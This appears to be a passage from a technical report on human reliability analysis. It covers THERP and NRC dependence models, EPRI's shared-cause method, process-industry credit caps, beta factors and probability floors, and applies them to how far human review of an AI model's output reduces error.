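Herberger and Boring suggest replacing certainty with the maximum conditional probability that the two rates allow, which is the smaller of 1 and the second rate divided by the first. Their high level is halfway between N and that maximum, their intermediate level halfway between N and high, and their low level halfway between N and intermediate, so no level can exceed the maximum. For the AI that errs in 10% of cases, the maximum is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2, and the levels are 0.11, 0.065 and 0.0425. In the running example, where the maximum is 1, their low level is 0.21 against THERP's 0.145, so their method makes some estimates more cautious.

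Whether the original formula is wrong depends on what N means. Yang and Park take it as the failure rate without any influence from earlier actions. Under that definition, if the AI errs 10% of the time, a reviewer with N = 0.02 who misses all of the AI's errors has an overall miss rate of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118, so a joint failure probability of 0.1 is possible. Testers who seed faults only in outputs that the AI got right would measure a miss rate of 2%. If they took 0.02 as the upper limit on joint failure, they would be wrong by a factor of 5. Complete dependence would give the right answer here because it doesn't use the reviewer's rate.

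### When failure makes the next failure less likely

THERP's dependence levels all either raise the probability of the second failure or leave it unchanged. Herberger and Boring also allow for negative dependence, as when an operator who has failed to start one pump becomes more likely to succeed in starting another. Their formulas for negative dependence use the lowest possible overlap instead of the highest. The lowest possible overlap is usually zero for rare failures, so high negative dependence halves N. In the running example, the reviewer would then miss 5% of the AI's errors, and harm would get through in 0.1% of cases.

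Models of dependence can overstate the probability that a second action fails after the first has failed. *Dependencies in HRA* (He, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) describes a result from an international study that compared analysts' predictions with the performance of crews in a simulator. The crews had lost the normal water supply to the steam generators and had to cool the reactor with an emergency method, pumping water in and venting it. Some failed to do so before the steam generators boiled dry, but all of those crews then succeeded before the core would have been damaged. Most of the analysts had used a THERP-based model of dependence, and most of their estimates of the probability of failure at this second action were above the range that the data supported.

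He and colleagues give three likely reasons. The crews had gained time to think, had learned from a flat reading on the level indicators that the instruments were unreliable, and no longer had to divide their attention among competing tasks. He and colleagues call the scenario a special case that risk models don't usually include. Even so, under complete dependence all of these crews would have failed twice.

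### Reasons for leaving the default

He and colleagues reviewed existing guidance for a group of Nordic nuclear operators and the Swedish regulator, and proposed five grounds for treating two human failures as independent:

- The operators succeed at another action in between.
- A long time separates the two actions.
- Different cues, such as separate alarms, prompt them.
- Different crews carry them out.
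- The second action would be necessary whether or not the first had failed, and the failure adds little to the workload.

They consider the last of these weaker than the others. Several of the guidelines behind the list add a condition, such as low stress.

Whaley and Kelly are less willing to accept that a long interval or a new crew breaks dependence, because beliefs shared across an organisation can outlast both. They attribute dependence between whole operator responses to a wrong understanding of the situation that persists from one action to the next. Information from any source breaks the dependence if it is strong enough to change that understanding. If the operators explain the information away, the dependence remains.

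Whaley and Kelly's example is a real event at a reactor that was shut down for work. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators isolated the leak within 17 minutes, after about 2,000 gallons of coolant had drained away. The NRC then assessed what would have happened if they had missed the leak. They would have had 70 minutes to inject water. A default analysis would set the probability that they failed to do so to 1, assuming that operators who had disbelieved one falling level reading would go on disbelieving it. Whaley and Kelly set the dependence to zero, because at a certain water level the cooling pumps would have begun to labour and set off alarms that nobody could reconcile with a full reactor.

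The kind of error also matters. If an operator understands the situation but presses the wrong button, Whaley and Kelly see no reason to expect a second failure. If the operator has misunderstood the situation, a second failure is more likely.

On this basis they argue that analysts using SPAR-H, a simplified method that the NRC uses, should assume independence unless they have a compelling reason to add dependence. THERP's default of dependence applied to small steps such as turning switches. SPAR-H estimates the failure of a whole response, such as recognising a leak and stopping it, and they argue that independence is more likely between whole responses. The two methods therefore start from opposite defaults because they divide the work at different levels of detail.

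### The NRC's step-by-step version

Kichline and colleagues' guidance, IDHEAS-DEP, applies complete dependence only when both actions use the same procedure, the first failure is likely because of a fault in that procedure (such as ambiguous or incorrect wording), and there is no opportunity to recover from the fault between the two actions. The second failure then has a probability of 1.

Otherwise the analyst asks whether the two actions share a function or system, happen close together in time, involve the same people, happen in the same place, or follow the same procedure. If all five answers are no, the analyst treats the failures as independent. Each yes leads to a list of specific ways the first failure could make the second more likely, with acceptable reasons for dismissing each. For instance, an analyst can dismiss groupthink if someone outside the crew is available to question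 its interpretation.

Every mechanism that remains gets a low, medium or high value. A mistaken picture of the situation carried over by the same crew counts as 0.05, 0.1 or 0.3. Where information is lacking, the analyst must choose high. The values then combine with the second action's own failure probability:

dependent probability = 1 − (1 − N) × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × …

Here each d is the value for one mechanism. With N = 0.10 and a single high value of 0.3, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37, which lies between THERP's moderate and high levels. The guidance has eleven such entries. With all eleven at their high values, the result is only 0.84, and it reaches 1 only if the operators have less time than the action takes. An NRC analyst with no information therefore ends up with high dependence, whereas the traditional rule would give a failure probability of 1.

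Ruling out every mechanism of dependence does not make the failures independent, because a minimum joint probability may still apply to the pair. A success between the two actions breaks the dependence, but only if it is relevant to both. For example, restoring power in the plant may not correct a wrong belief in the control room.

### Refitting the formulas to data

Yang and Park tried to replace the assumed weights with measured ones. Student operators on a simplified simulator raised a reactor's power from 2% to 50%. The researchers used students because professionals made almost no errors on so simple a simulator. For pairs of actions in the procedure, they counted how often the second failed among participants who had failed the first, and solved the general formula for a:

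a = (conditional failure rate − N)/(1 − N)

| Steps in the procedure | Trials | Both failed | Second fails, given first | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 and 8.4 | 15 | 2 | 0.53 | 53% |
| 4.1 and 9.2 | 12 | 1 | 0.33 | 33% |
| 4.4.1 and 4.4.2 | 16 | 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 5.2 and 6.3.1 | 15 | 1 | 0.53 | 53% |
| 6.3.1 and 6.3.2 | 15 | 2 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 6.3.2 and 8.3 | 15 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
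| 8.4 and 8.7.1 | 15 | 1 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 8.4 and 9.2 | 12 | 1 | 0.25 | 25% |

Every weight is above the 5% and 14% of THERP's low and moderate levels, and two are 100%, which is complete dependence. At face value, this suggests that the low and moderate levels are too optimistic, but the 100% for steps 4.4.1 and 4.4.2 comes from one student who failed both.

The estimates also depend on N, which Yang and Park couldn't measure. They assumed 0.001, SPAR-H's standard value for carrying out an action, although the students failed step 8.4 in a third of trials. If N for that step were 0.33, the weight for steps 4.1 and 8.4 would drop from 53% to about 30%. Yang and Park rejected the observed rate because earlier failures may have inflated it. That is a fair concern, but students on an unfamiliar simulator surely fail more than once in a thousand attempts, so this alone probably makes the weights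 too high.

Yang and Park then tested which features of a pair predicted its weight. A change of screen area lowered the estimated weight by 26 percentage points, a change of task type by 40 and a change of error type by 22. A change in the kind of thinking raised it by 28 points. They suggest that diagnosing a problem and acting on it are often two phases of one task, so a mistake in the diagnosis carries over to the action. Their model explained 37% of the variation. They call the work preliminary and offer no replacement for the five formulas. In *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026) propose a network of linked probabilities as an alternative to predefined levels.

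### EPRI's named causes

In 2025 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, published a method that drops the default assumption of complete dependence. Thornsbury and colleagues, who describe it, complain that the traditional rule produces thousands to tens of thousands of combinations of human failures, all of which analysts have to evaluate, usually at the end of the project. They say the results are often conservative and not worth the effort.

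The EPRI method, Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms, starts from causes. Analysts group operator actions that serve the same safety function or support system. For each group, they must be able to describe how a single failure, typically one of understanding, would defeat every action in it. That shared failure becomes a separate event in the fault tree, and each action can then fail either for its own reasons or because the shared event occurs. Analysts must define the groups so that they are independent of one another, and may justify that independence with the usual reasons, such as a change of crew, a different goal or an intervening success.

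The method lets analysts set the probability of the shared event to the lowest probability of a failure of understanding among the actions in the group. This has the same form as the upper Fréchet bound, since a cause that makes every action fail can't occur more often than the most reliable action fails. Thornsbury and colleagues restrict this approach to groups with similar probabilities (within a factor of ten, as a rule of thumb). For other groups, analysts estimate the shared failure directly, with the same techniques they use for single actions.

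Thornsbury and colleagues' worked example has seven actions that protect the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps. The least reliable, such as lining up an alternative water supply within ten minutes, fail with probability 0.035. The most reliable, a last-chance shutdown of the pumps within half an hour, fails with probability 0.00057. If an analyst applied the traditional default to these two actions, with the water supply first, the chance of both failing would be 0.035, about 60 times the Fréchet limit of 0.00057. The default can be this pessimistic because it ignores the second action's reliability.

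The two EPRI approaches gave different answers for this group. The lowest probability of a failure of understanding was 0.00014, which was supposed to be the maximum for the shared failure. In the direct estimate, the analysts found no ordinary cause that could defeat all seven actions, so they added a general one, in which the crew concentrates on the wrong problem, and assigned it the recommended value of 0.0005. This could be more than three times the supposed maximum because the technique behind the 0.00014 has no category for working on the wrong problem. Thornsbury and colleagues cite an event at the H.B. Robinson plant, where the crew ignored seal cooling during a fire. A Fréchet limit is not safe if the rates used to calculate it leave out a cause of failure, and a test of a reviewer can leave out causes just as easily.

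A peer review in April 2026 found no fundamental flaw in the method. The reviewers regarded the identification of shared causes as its key feature and asked for more documentation of the technical basis because the approach is so new. They also suggested more testing and guidance for hazards such as earthquakes. EPRI has promised the documentation and a further review. The method's weakness is that only a small catch-all value covers causes nobody thinks of. Under the traditional default, overlooking a cause does no harm because the analyst has already assumed the worst case, complete dependence.

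### Which reasons could apply to a reviewer of AI output

All of these methods concern people acting one after another. Their developers did not extend them to cases where an AI acts first, and some of the reasons for assuming independence are weaker in those cases.

A reviewer who begins by reading the AI's answer starts with the AI's interpretation. The two are different "crews", but the reviewer lacks the fresh view of the plant that makes a second crew count as independent. A time interval before the review doesn't help much either. Intervals work for operators because a mistaken idea fades from memory, but the AI's mistake is still on the page a week later. The review would take place whether or not the AI had erred, which satisfies the fifth Nordic ground, but He and colleagues trust that ground least.

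When a person reviews an AI's output, there are usually no intervening successes or new alarms. The simulator crews recovered because the plant kept changing, which gave them new evidence. A wrong dose in a draft prescription triggers no alarm by itself. An automatic check of the dose against the patient's weight could provide one, if it takes the weight from the original record rather than the AI's summary.

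The most promising reason to assume less than complete dependence is that the human reviewer has evidence separate from the AI's output. A court clerk who reads the case file and decides whether the legal requirements are met before seeing the AI's recommendation has evidence that the AI could not have distorted. If the clerk reads only the AI's summary of the file, any error in the summary becomes part of the clerk's evidence. Many review processes fall between these cases because the source is one click away, and an analyst would need to know how often reviewers open it.

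Whaley and Kelly's distinction between slips and misunderstandings also applies to AI errors. If an AI transposes two digits in an otherwise sound calculation, the reviewer still understands the case and may notice the error. If it misreads a clause in a contract and explains its reading fluently, the reviewer may adopt the misreading. A single dependence level for all of an AI's errors would average over these two kinds.

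Human review of AI output can fully meet the NRC's narrow test for complete dependence. Suppose an organisation gives its AI and its reviewers the same benefits rulebook, and one rule is out of date. The AI follows the rule and makes an error, and the reviewer checks the output against the same rule and approves it. If no other source could reveal the problem, the review earns no credit for that class of error, however careful the reviewer is.

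In the nuclear methods, a second person who checks an operator's work is a close parallel to human review. Whaley and Kelly say they can't think of an accident sequence in which one whole response serves as the check on another. Checking belongs to the level of small steps, where THERP makes dependence the rule, so SPAR-H's milder default gives little support for treating a reviewer as independent. They add that dependence is likely when the checker knows and trusts the operator and doesn't work from a form. SPAR-H also sets a minimum of moderate dependence for a second checker and high dependence for a third or fourth, unless the analyst documents a compelling reason for less. In the running example, a second reviewer who misses 10% of planted errors would be assumed to miss at least 23% of the errors that had already got past the AI and the first reviewer.

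## Fixed caps on credit for a human response

Refineries, chemical plants and fuel depots mostly use a simpler rule than the nuclear industry's dependence levels. Analysts may credit an operator's response to an alarm with reducing the estimated risk by a factor of 10 at most, even if they calculate a larger reduction.

The rule belongs to layer-of-protection analysis, which starts with how often something goes wrong and multiplies that frequency by the chance that each safeguard fails when needed. BSI's *BS IEC 61511-3:2003* (2003), the British edition of one part of an international standard, has a worked example about a reactor that loses its cooling water once every ten years. An alarm warns of the low flow, and an operator should then shut off the steam. The analysts give this response a failure probability of 0.1. They also multiply by 0.1 for the automatic temperature control, 0.1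 for precautions against sparks, 0.1 for keeping people out of the area and 0.01 for a relief valve. The result is one serious accident every ten million years, compared with one every million years if the operator's response is left out.

Engineers call the 0.1 a probability of failure on demand, where the demand is the event the safeguard must handle. When a person reviews an AI's output, the demand is an AI error, so the equivalent quantity is the conditional miss rate m, not the reviewer's overall miss rate p_H.

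### How the limit reached the operator

Engineers usually trace the factor of 10 to IEC 61511, the standard that the worked example illustrates. The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes it for safety instruments in process plants. In the first part, IEC (2003) requires that the risk reduction factor of a basic process control system, the ordinary automation that keeps a plant running, "shall be below 10" when analysts count it as a protection layer. The clause is about equipment and doesn't mention operators. The next clause allows a larger factor if engineers design the control system to the full standard.

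IEC gives no data for the limit and comments only that the control system may itself have caused the event. But the number matches the standard's grading scheme, which sorts safety systems built to the standard into four safety integrity levels. The lowest level covers risk reduction factors from just above 10 up to 100, so a limit of 10 separates equipment that has been through the standard's design process from equipment that hasn't.

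The limit applies to the operator's response because alarms usually come through the control system. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, British regulators and companies wrote guidance on preventing tanks from overflowing. That guidance, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009), cites IEC's clause and limits an alarm delivered through the control system to a factor of "at best 10". The limit covers the sensor, the device that sounds the alarm, the operator and the valve or pump together. Any one of them may have a failure probability below 0.1, but a probability that low can't be claimed for the whole chain.

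The group does give a reason for a companion limit on how rarely analysts may assume that the control system fails. Plants may make small changes to ordinary control equipment without the checks that the standard requires for safety equipment. This is a sensible reason to distrust a figure calculated for the equipment, but it is not evidence of how often operators respond correctly.

A non-binding annex to the third part of the standard also lists 0.1 as a typical failure probability for an operator's response to alarms. The same table gives 0.01 to 0.0001 for a trained person under no stress and 0.5 to 1.0 for a person under stress. An analyst could reasonably put a real emergency in either of these last two categories, and the choice can change the failure probability by a factor of up to 10,000. BSI takes the method from a 1993 book of chemical industry guidelines and gives no measurements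 for any of these values. In the worked example, the analysts use 0.1 because an operator is always in the control room.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates these sites, has a similar figure. HSE's *Control systems* gives 0.1 as the typical assumption for a well-designed system and 0.01 as the best that exceptional care might achieve, again without data. A later HSE document, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, keeps the factor of 10 as a boundary, above which the alarm and the operator together count as a safety instrumented system and have to meet the full standard. It explicitly leaves open what reliability an analyst should assign to the operator.

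Credit is also limited under the full standard. The Process Safety Leadership Group supports an industry recommendation that no system relying on an operator's response should be credited with more than the lowest integrity level. The highest risk reduction factor available is therefore 100, and only for a system shown to justify it.

### What evidence there is

Some evidence bears on the cap's value, although nobody seems to have derived the cap from it. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) cites figures from 1983 for nuclear control rooms. Operators had a 90% chance of diagnosing a problem correctly if they had at least 10 minutes, and a 99% chance if they had 40. A failure probability of 0.1 is about right for an operator with 10 minutes, at least for the diagnosis. For an operator with 40 minutes, an analyst could argue for a risk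 reduction factor of 100, but the cap would limit the claim to 10.

Bridges and colleagues, who are process safety consultants, also report drills at chemical plants belonging to three companies. In each drill, a supervisor handed an operator a card naming an alarm and timed the response. Operators responded correctly and in time in all 98 drills, which covered 12 alarms. Average response times ranged from 2 to 7 minutes, and the limits from 10 to 30 minutes.

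If the 98 drills are similar enough to pool, they support a failure probability below about 3% with 95% confidence. The evidence for any single alarm is much weaker, because it takes 29 successes in a row to support a limit of 10% and no alarm had more than 12 drills. The drills also started with the card, so they did not test whether an operator would have noticed the alarm. The gap between 3% and 10% may be a fair allowance for that and for the stress of a real emergency, but it is a guess.

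Bridges and colleagues also give a method for calculating the failure probability. They start from 0.0008 and multiply by factors for practice, fatigue, procedures and other conditions. For an operator who practises a response once a year in otherwise standard conditions, the result is about 0.022, but the analyst must still claim 0.1. If the operator is also slightly tired, which doubles the figure, and the written procedure is accurate but badly laid out, which triples it, the result is 0.13. This is above 0.1, so the analyst cannot claim any credit. The scheme therefore allows only a credit of 10, for a claimed failure probability of 0.1, or a credit of 1, which is no credit.

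### What a cap does to the estimate

In a calculation, the cap takes the place of the unknown conditional miss rate:

claimed joint failure probability = p_A × c

Here c is the cap expressed as a failure probability, such as 0.1 for a factor of 10. The true joint failure probability is p_A × m, so the claim is conservative only if m is at most c. The same formula applies when evidence supports a limit on m, but here the limit comes from a convention.

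In the running example, the AI errs in 2% of cases and c is 0.1, so the claim is always 0.002, even when the convention is wrong.

| Reviewer's true m | True joint failure probability | Claim of 0.002 is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.001 | twice the true value |
| 0.10 | 0.002 | exact |
| 0.145 | 0.0029 | two thirds of the true value |
| 0.50 | 0.010 | a fifth of the true value |
| 1 | 0.020 | a tenth of the true value |

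The claim of 0.002 equals the independence product because the reviewer's overall miss rate p_H is also 0.10. Applying the cap gives the same number as ignoring dependence altogether, so the cap adds no protection here, even though it looks cautious.

The cap does add protection when the reviewer's measured miss rate is below c. If the reviewer missed only 2% of planted errors, multiplying the two failure rates would give 0.0004, and the cap would raise this to 0.002. The estimate would stay conservative unless dependence made the reviewer more than five times as likely to miss the AI's own errors as planted ones. In general, this margin is c divided by p_H.

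The nuclear industry's dependence formulas give an idea of how much dependence that margin allows. The value 0.145 in the table is the result at the low level of THERP, the nuclear method described earlier, for a reviewer who misses 10% of errors unaided. Low is the mildest dependence on that scale, yet the result exceeds the running example's cap of 0.1. To stay within the cap at that level, the reviewer's unaided miss rate would have to be about 5% or less. At the moderate level, even a reviewer who missed no errors unaided would exceed the cap, because the formula's minimum is 0.14.

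A larger c is safer and gives less credit. At c = 1 the cap becomes complete dependence.

Caps also lead to errors when analysts use them as estimates. A cap of 0.1 means an analyst should not claim a lower failure probability, but it is not evidence that the true probability is 0.1. The guidance makes this mistake easy, because HSE's 0.1 is an assumption about a typical operator, and Bridges and colleagues let an analyst who can rule out four warning signs use 0.1 with no further calculation. Suppose an AI fails with probability 0.02 and its human reviewer misses 20% of planted errors. An analyst who uses 0.1 for the reviewer gets a combined failure probability of 0.002, when the measured miss rate would give 0.004 even if the two failures were independent.

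The cap applies to each response separately, so it doesn't limit the total credit. With two reviewers, each capped at 0.1, the claimed probability of combined failure in the running example falls to 0.0002, although the true probability can still be as high as 0.02. The process industry has a partial remedy for its control systems. In a podcast on the standard, the consultancy Kenexis describes a limit of two items per scenario, which would hold total credit to a factor of 100 if each item had a factor of 10. Nuclear analysts use a more direct remedy, setting a minimum joint probability for combinations of human failures.

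### Percentages of drivers

The car industry also gives credit for human action in fixed steps, but it counts people instead of occasions. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of cars' electronic systems, engineers judge how many drivers could avoid harm if a given fault occurred.

| Controllability class | Drivers or others able to avoid harm | Highest m the class allows |
|---|---|---|
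| C1, simply controllable | at least 99% | 0.01 |
| C2, normally controllable | at least 90% | 0.10 |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | fewer than 90% | no limit |

A further class, C0, covers faults that drivers can control in general. A fault's class helps to decide how rigorously the manufacturer must engineer the system. For a fault that could kill someone in an everyday driving situation, C3 requires the strictest of four grades, C2 the next and C1 the one below that. The credit for a driver's response has no single ceiling and is larger for faults that are easier to control. C3 gives no credit, so a fault that 85% of drivers could handle is treated the same as one that nobody could.

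These classes have an advantage over the alarm cap because engineers can cause the fault on a test track and count the drivers who recover, which measures m directly. A review process could be tested in the same way by giving reviewers the AI's real errors mixed with its correct outputs. The sample size problem is the same as with the alarm drills. If 20 test drivers all recover, the true share could still be as low as 86%, and supporting class C2 with 95% confidence would again take 29 recoveries out of 29.

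Counting people is less suitable for review. Many different drivers may each meet a fault once, so a 90% class describes the risk across all of them fairly well, but an organisation may have only one reviewer. If one reviewer in ten can't recognise a certain kind of error, and the organisation has hired that one, m for such errors is 1.

### From alarms to AI review

The 0.1 alarm cap assumes that the person's evidence comes from a separate instrument, so it may not suit human review of an AI. The Process Safety Leadership Group does not allow credit for an alarm that comes from the same tank gauge whose failure started the problem. A reviewer who sees only the AI's output is in much the same position as an operator watching the broken gauge.

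The group's report also has separate guidance on people who check each other's work, which is a closer match to reviewing an AI. It contains no standard factor of 10 for checking. Analysts have to explain why the checker would spot an error that the person who made it did not. If the error came from a source of information that both people used, the group thinks the check has no benefit. The guidance describes four levels of dependence between worker and checker, from complete to low, but leaves the probabilities to specialists. An analyst who is in doubt gives the check no credit.

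One of the group's examples fits AI review well. A checker confirms that a valve is closed but doesn't notice that it is the wrong valve, because the first worker chose which one to look at. Similarly, a reviewer may confirm that a contract clause says what the AI claims without asking whether a different clause decides the matter.

Operators responding to an alarm also know that something is wrong. In the running example, the AI is right in 9,800 of 10,000 cases, and nothing marks the 200 errors. The card drills had a 100% success rate partly because the card alerted operators to the problem. The equivalent test for a reviewer would be to correct an output after being told that it contains an error. Passing this test wouldn't show that the reviewer would have found the error unprompted.

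The operator's task after the alarm is also narrow. A written guide sets out the steps for each alarm, and Bridges and colleagues exclude any response that requires diagnosing a novel fault. They usually allow ten minutes for deciding what to do. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on every output would review 48 in an eight-hour day, far fewer than many review processes expect.

The alarm cap is arguably too strict for a practised review task, such as entering a correction, because a reviewer at a desk faces no emergency and the 2003 table gives failure probabilities of 0.01 or lower for trained people who are not under stress. That argument is much weaker for noticing an error that nobody has pointed out. The committees that Shi and colleagues tested faced no emergency either, and they still failed on 63% of the items that the AI model got wrong, though they were answering questions, not reviewing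 answers.

Adding an automatic check against the original records, such as the dose check suggested earlier, can make a review process more like an alarm. Suppose the check flags 60% of the AI's errors and reviewers act correctly on 90% of the flags, as the alarm cap assumes. If they catch none of the unflagged errors, m is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46 and the credit is about 2. If they catch half of the unflagged errors, m is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26 and the credit is nearly 4. Even in this favourable design, the credit reaches 10 only if reviewers also catch 90% of the unflagged errors.

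## Beta factors and minimum joint probabilities

Capping the credit for each safeguard doesn't limit the total credit for several of them. Engineers limit the total in two ways. A beta factor keeps the joint failure probability above a fixed share of a single component's failure probability, so the limit falls as the components improve. A floor sets a minimum joint failure probability, such as 1 in 100,000, that stays the same however good the components or the people are.

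### How a beta factor works

The beta factor dates from 1974, when nuclear engineers needed a way to account for single events that disable several backup components at once. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, in *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, found 20 versions of it. The original model divides a component's failures into those with a cause of their own and those whose cause also fails its partner. If Q is the probability that the component fails and β (beta) is the shared fraction, then:

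shared part = β × Q

independent part = (1 − β) × Q

Two like components both fail if the shared cause occurs, or if each happens to fail for its own reasons:

joint failure probability ≈ β × Q + ((1 − β) × Q)²

Suppose two backup generators each fail to start 2% of the time and β is 0.1. The shared part of each generator's failure probability is 0.002 and the independent part is 0.018. The chance that both fail is 0.002 + 0.018², or about 0.0023, compared with 0.0004 if all failures were independent. If better maintenance cuts each generator's failure rate to 0.2% and β stays at 0.1, the estimate that assumes independence falls a hundredfold, to 0.000004, but the beta-factor estimate falls only about elevenfold, to 0.0002.

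The credit for the second generator therefore cannot exceed 1/β, which is 10 here. A beta of 0.1 has much the same effect as the process industry's cap of 10 on an operator's response, except that the analyst also adds the independent failures. The model closely resembles THERP's formulas too, and a beta of 0.1 lies between their weights for low dependence (0.05) and moderate dependence (0.14).

In the original model, the shared cause disables every component in the group, so a third generator would lower the joint probability only from 0.0023 to 0.0020. Govardhan Rao and colleagues report that the model predicts reliability well for pairs but underestimates it for larger groups.

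### Scoring a system to get beta

Engineers with enough records can estimate beta by counting how many past failures affected more than one component, but such failures are rare. Rowlands and El-Shanawany (2014), in *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models*, studied Britain's gas-cooled reactors, a small fleet with many parts that no other reactors use. Their preliminary counts gave a value of zero for shared failures of three or more components.

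Without records, engineers score the system's defences against shared failures. Part 6 of IEC 61508, a standard for electrical and electronic safety systems in any industry, contains a widely used scoring method for hardware. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, describe it as 37 questions about eight kinds of defence, including physical separation, diversity of design, staff training and control of temperature and vibration. Each answer earns points, and the number of points depends on whether the equipment tests itself for dangerous faults. The standard then uses one beta for dangerous failures that the tests miss and another, β_D, for those they detect:

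rate of shared failures = β × rate of undetected failures + β_D × rate of detected failures

The standard gives no reason for the number of points each answer earns. Govardhan Rao and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle to improving the checklist, because nobody can work out how many points a new question should be worth. They propose 33 more questions and an existing formula that avoids the problem. The formula starts from a maximum beta of 10% for an industry with a strong safety culture, 20% for a moderate one and 30% for a poor one, and reduces it according to the defences in place, at best to a tenth of the maximum. The maximum values come from judgement and experience.

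R. A. Humphreys published a method for scoring beta in 1987, and a later version became a foundation for the hardware model in IEC 61508. The analyst grades eight defences from A (poor) to E (ideal), adds up the points and divides by 51,000. The worst grades throughout give a beta of 0.3 and the best give 0.001, so the method attributes one failure in a thousand to a shared cause even when every defence is ideal. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) explains that the scale ends at these values because they matched the highest and lowest shares of dependent failures in the literature of the time.

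A rival method from the same year calculates beta by multiplying 19 scores between 0 and 1, where 0 is a strong defence. Shorthill and colleagues point out that one good defence can make beta low even when the other 18 are almost useless. If 18 defences score 0.99 and one scores 0.1, beta is only 0.083.

British gas-cooled reactors use a method derived from these that has eight categories. Its weights came from electrical systems and discussions with engineers, and Rowlands and El-Shanawany call it "largely divorced from real operational experience". They cite one comparison in which it gave significantly higher probabilities of shared failure than a method that used plant data. EDF Energy, which operates the reactors, commissioned a study of a replacement whose parameters come from operating experience.

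### Software betas in 2022

Identical copies of a program contain the same bugs, so a hardware beta of 0.3 or less may be far too low for them. Shorthill and colleagues adapted Humphreys's method to a reactor shutdown system in which eight processors run the same program. The processors are in four pairs, and each pair reads its own sensors.

They raised the top of the beta range from 0.3 to 0.999 and gave almost half the weight to two of the eight questions. These cover how similar the copies are to each other and how much they share inputs, which matters because a bug causes failures only when particular inputs trigger it. The software beta was 0.429 for a failure of all eight processors and 0.568 for a failure of both processors in one group, so shared causes accounted for 99.7% of a processor's software failures. For the hardware of the same processors, the betas were 0.045 and 0.123.

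Shorthill and colleagues note that the result matches their expectation that copies of the same software mostly fail together. But they had rewritten the weights with that expectation in mind, so the agreement is not evidence for the numbers. They offered the method for making estimates when there is almost no operating data.

*Common Cause Failure Evaluation* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a blunter approach that the nuclear industry had already proposed in guidance from 2021. Analysts again assume complete dependence, so a shared software fault makes the whole system fail with probability 1, and they calculate how much the plant's risk rises. Bao and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the software betas, object that this assumption could hide much of the safety benefit of replacing old analogue equipment. In February 2022 the NRC held a public meeting on whether to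 allow alternatives that use risk estimates.

The later review of beta models lists the 2022 method as one of 20, and the 2024 proposal adds questions about programmable controllers without adopting the software weights. Shorthill and colleagues left non-identical components for future research, and an AI and its reviewer are clearly not identical.

### When the two components are unlike

The beta formula uses a single failure rate for both components. Shorthill and colleagues warn that if the rates differ, the same shared event gets a different probability depending on which rate the analyst starts from. Once the analyst has settled on a shared part, s, the rest follows as before:

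joint failure probability ≈ s + (p_A − s) × (p_H − s)

In the running example, with β = 0.1, an analyst could calculate the shared part from the smaller rate, the larger rate, or their geometric mean, √(0.02 × 0.10) ≈ 0.0447.

| Source of the shared part | Shared part | Joint failure probability | Conditional miss rate | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller rate, 0.02 | 0.0020 | 0.0038 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
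| Geometric mean, 0.0447 | 0.0045 | 0.0060 | 0.30 | 3.4 |
| Larger rate, 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0109 | 0.55 | 1.8 |

The same beta and the same two failure rates give answers that differ almost threefold.

Applying β to the smaller rate can't produce an impossible answer. It gives the independence product, 0.002, when β = 0 and the upper Fréchet bound, 0.02, when β = 1. With the geometric mean, the shared part exceeds 0.02 once β is above about 0.45, which would mean more shared failures than AI errors. With the larger rate, this happens once β exceeds 0.2. In general, the geometric mean avoids this only while β is below the square root of the ratio of the smaller rate to the larger.

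The geometric mean also behaves oddly as the AI improves. If the AI's error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, the credit for the reviewer falls from 3.4 to 1.4, although the reviewer hasn't changed. At 0.1% the credit disappears. A drop in credit is plausible if the remaining errors are the hardest to spot, but the formula produces the drop either way. Under the smaller-rate rule, the credit stays at about 5.3. Which result is more accurate depends on the kind of errors that remain, and neither formula accounts for this.

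### Limits on what redundancy can buy

A beta factor limits how much a second component can lower the calculated probability of joint failure, but an analyst can still reach a tiny figure by starting from a small failure rate or a small beta. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), warns inspectors in *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023) that continuing to add backup equipment doesn't allow an operator to claim ever higher reliability. Inspectors should expect "an appropriate common cause cut-off", a limit on the reliability claimed for the whole group, which the operator has to justify. ONR also expects operators to explicitly address shared causes wherever they rely on redundant or diverse "components, measurements, or actions", a phrase broad enough to include people. These expectations come from ONR's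 *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), which inspectors are meant to apply with judgement and which is not meant to serve by itself as a design standard.

### Minimum probabilities for people

American analysts commonly use a numerical cut-off for human actions. In 2005 the NRC's good practices for human reliability analysis advised that the combined probability of all the human failures in one accident sequence should not fall below about 0.00001 (1E-05) unless the analyst could justify a lower value. The NRC argued that analysts leave out many causes that several human failures could share, such as a heart attack, and that it is hard to defend a claim that none of them can happen. EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010) includes the suggestion that the NRC may have meant the figure as a trigger for rechecking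 the analysis, but many analysts have treated it as an absolute limit.

Other methods set a minimum error probability for a single human action. NARA, a method for estimating human error, has several fixed minimums for different conditions, called "human performance limiting values". Analysts apply them whenever the ordinary calculation gives a very low figure, on the grounds that nobody can foresee everything. SPAR-H has an implicit minimum of 0.0000125 for diagnosing a problem, because analysts can multiply the starting value only by set factors.

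MERMOS, another method for estimating human error, adds an allowance for the unforeseen to the calculated figure:

failure probability = sum over the failure scenarios the analysts identified + residual

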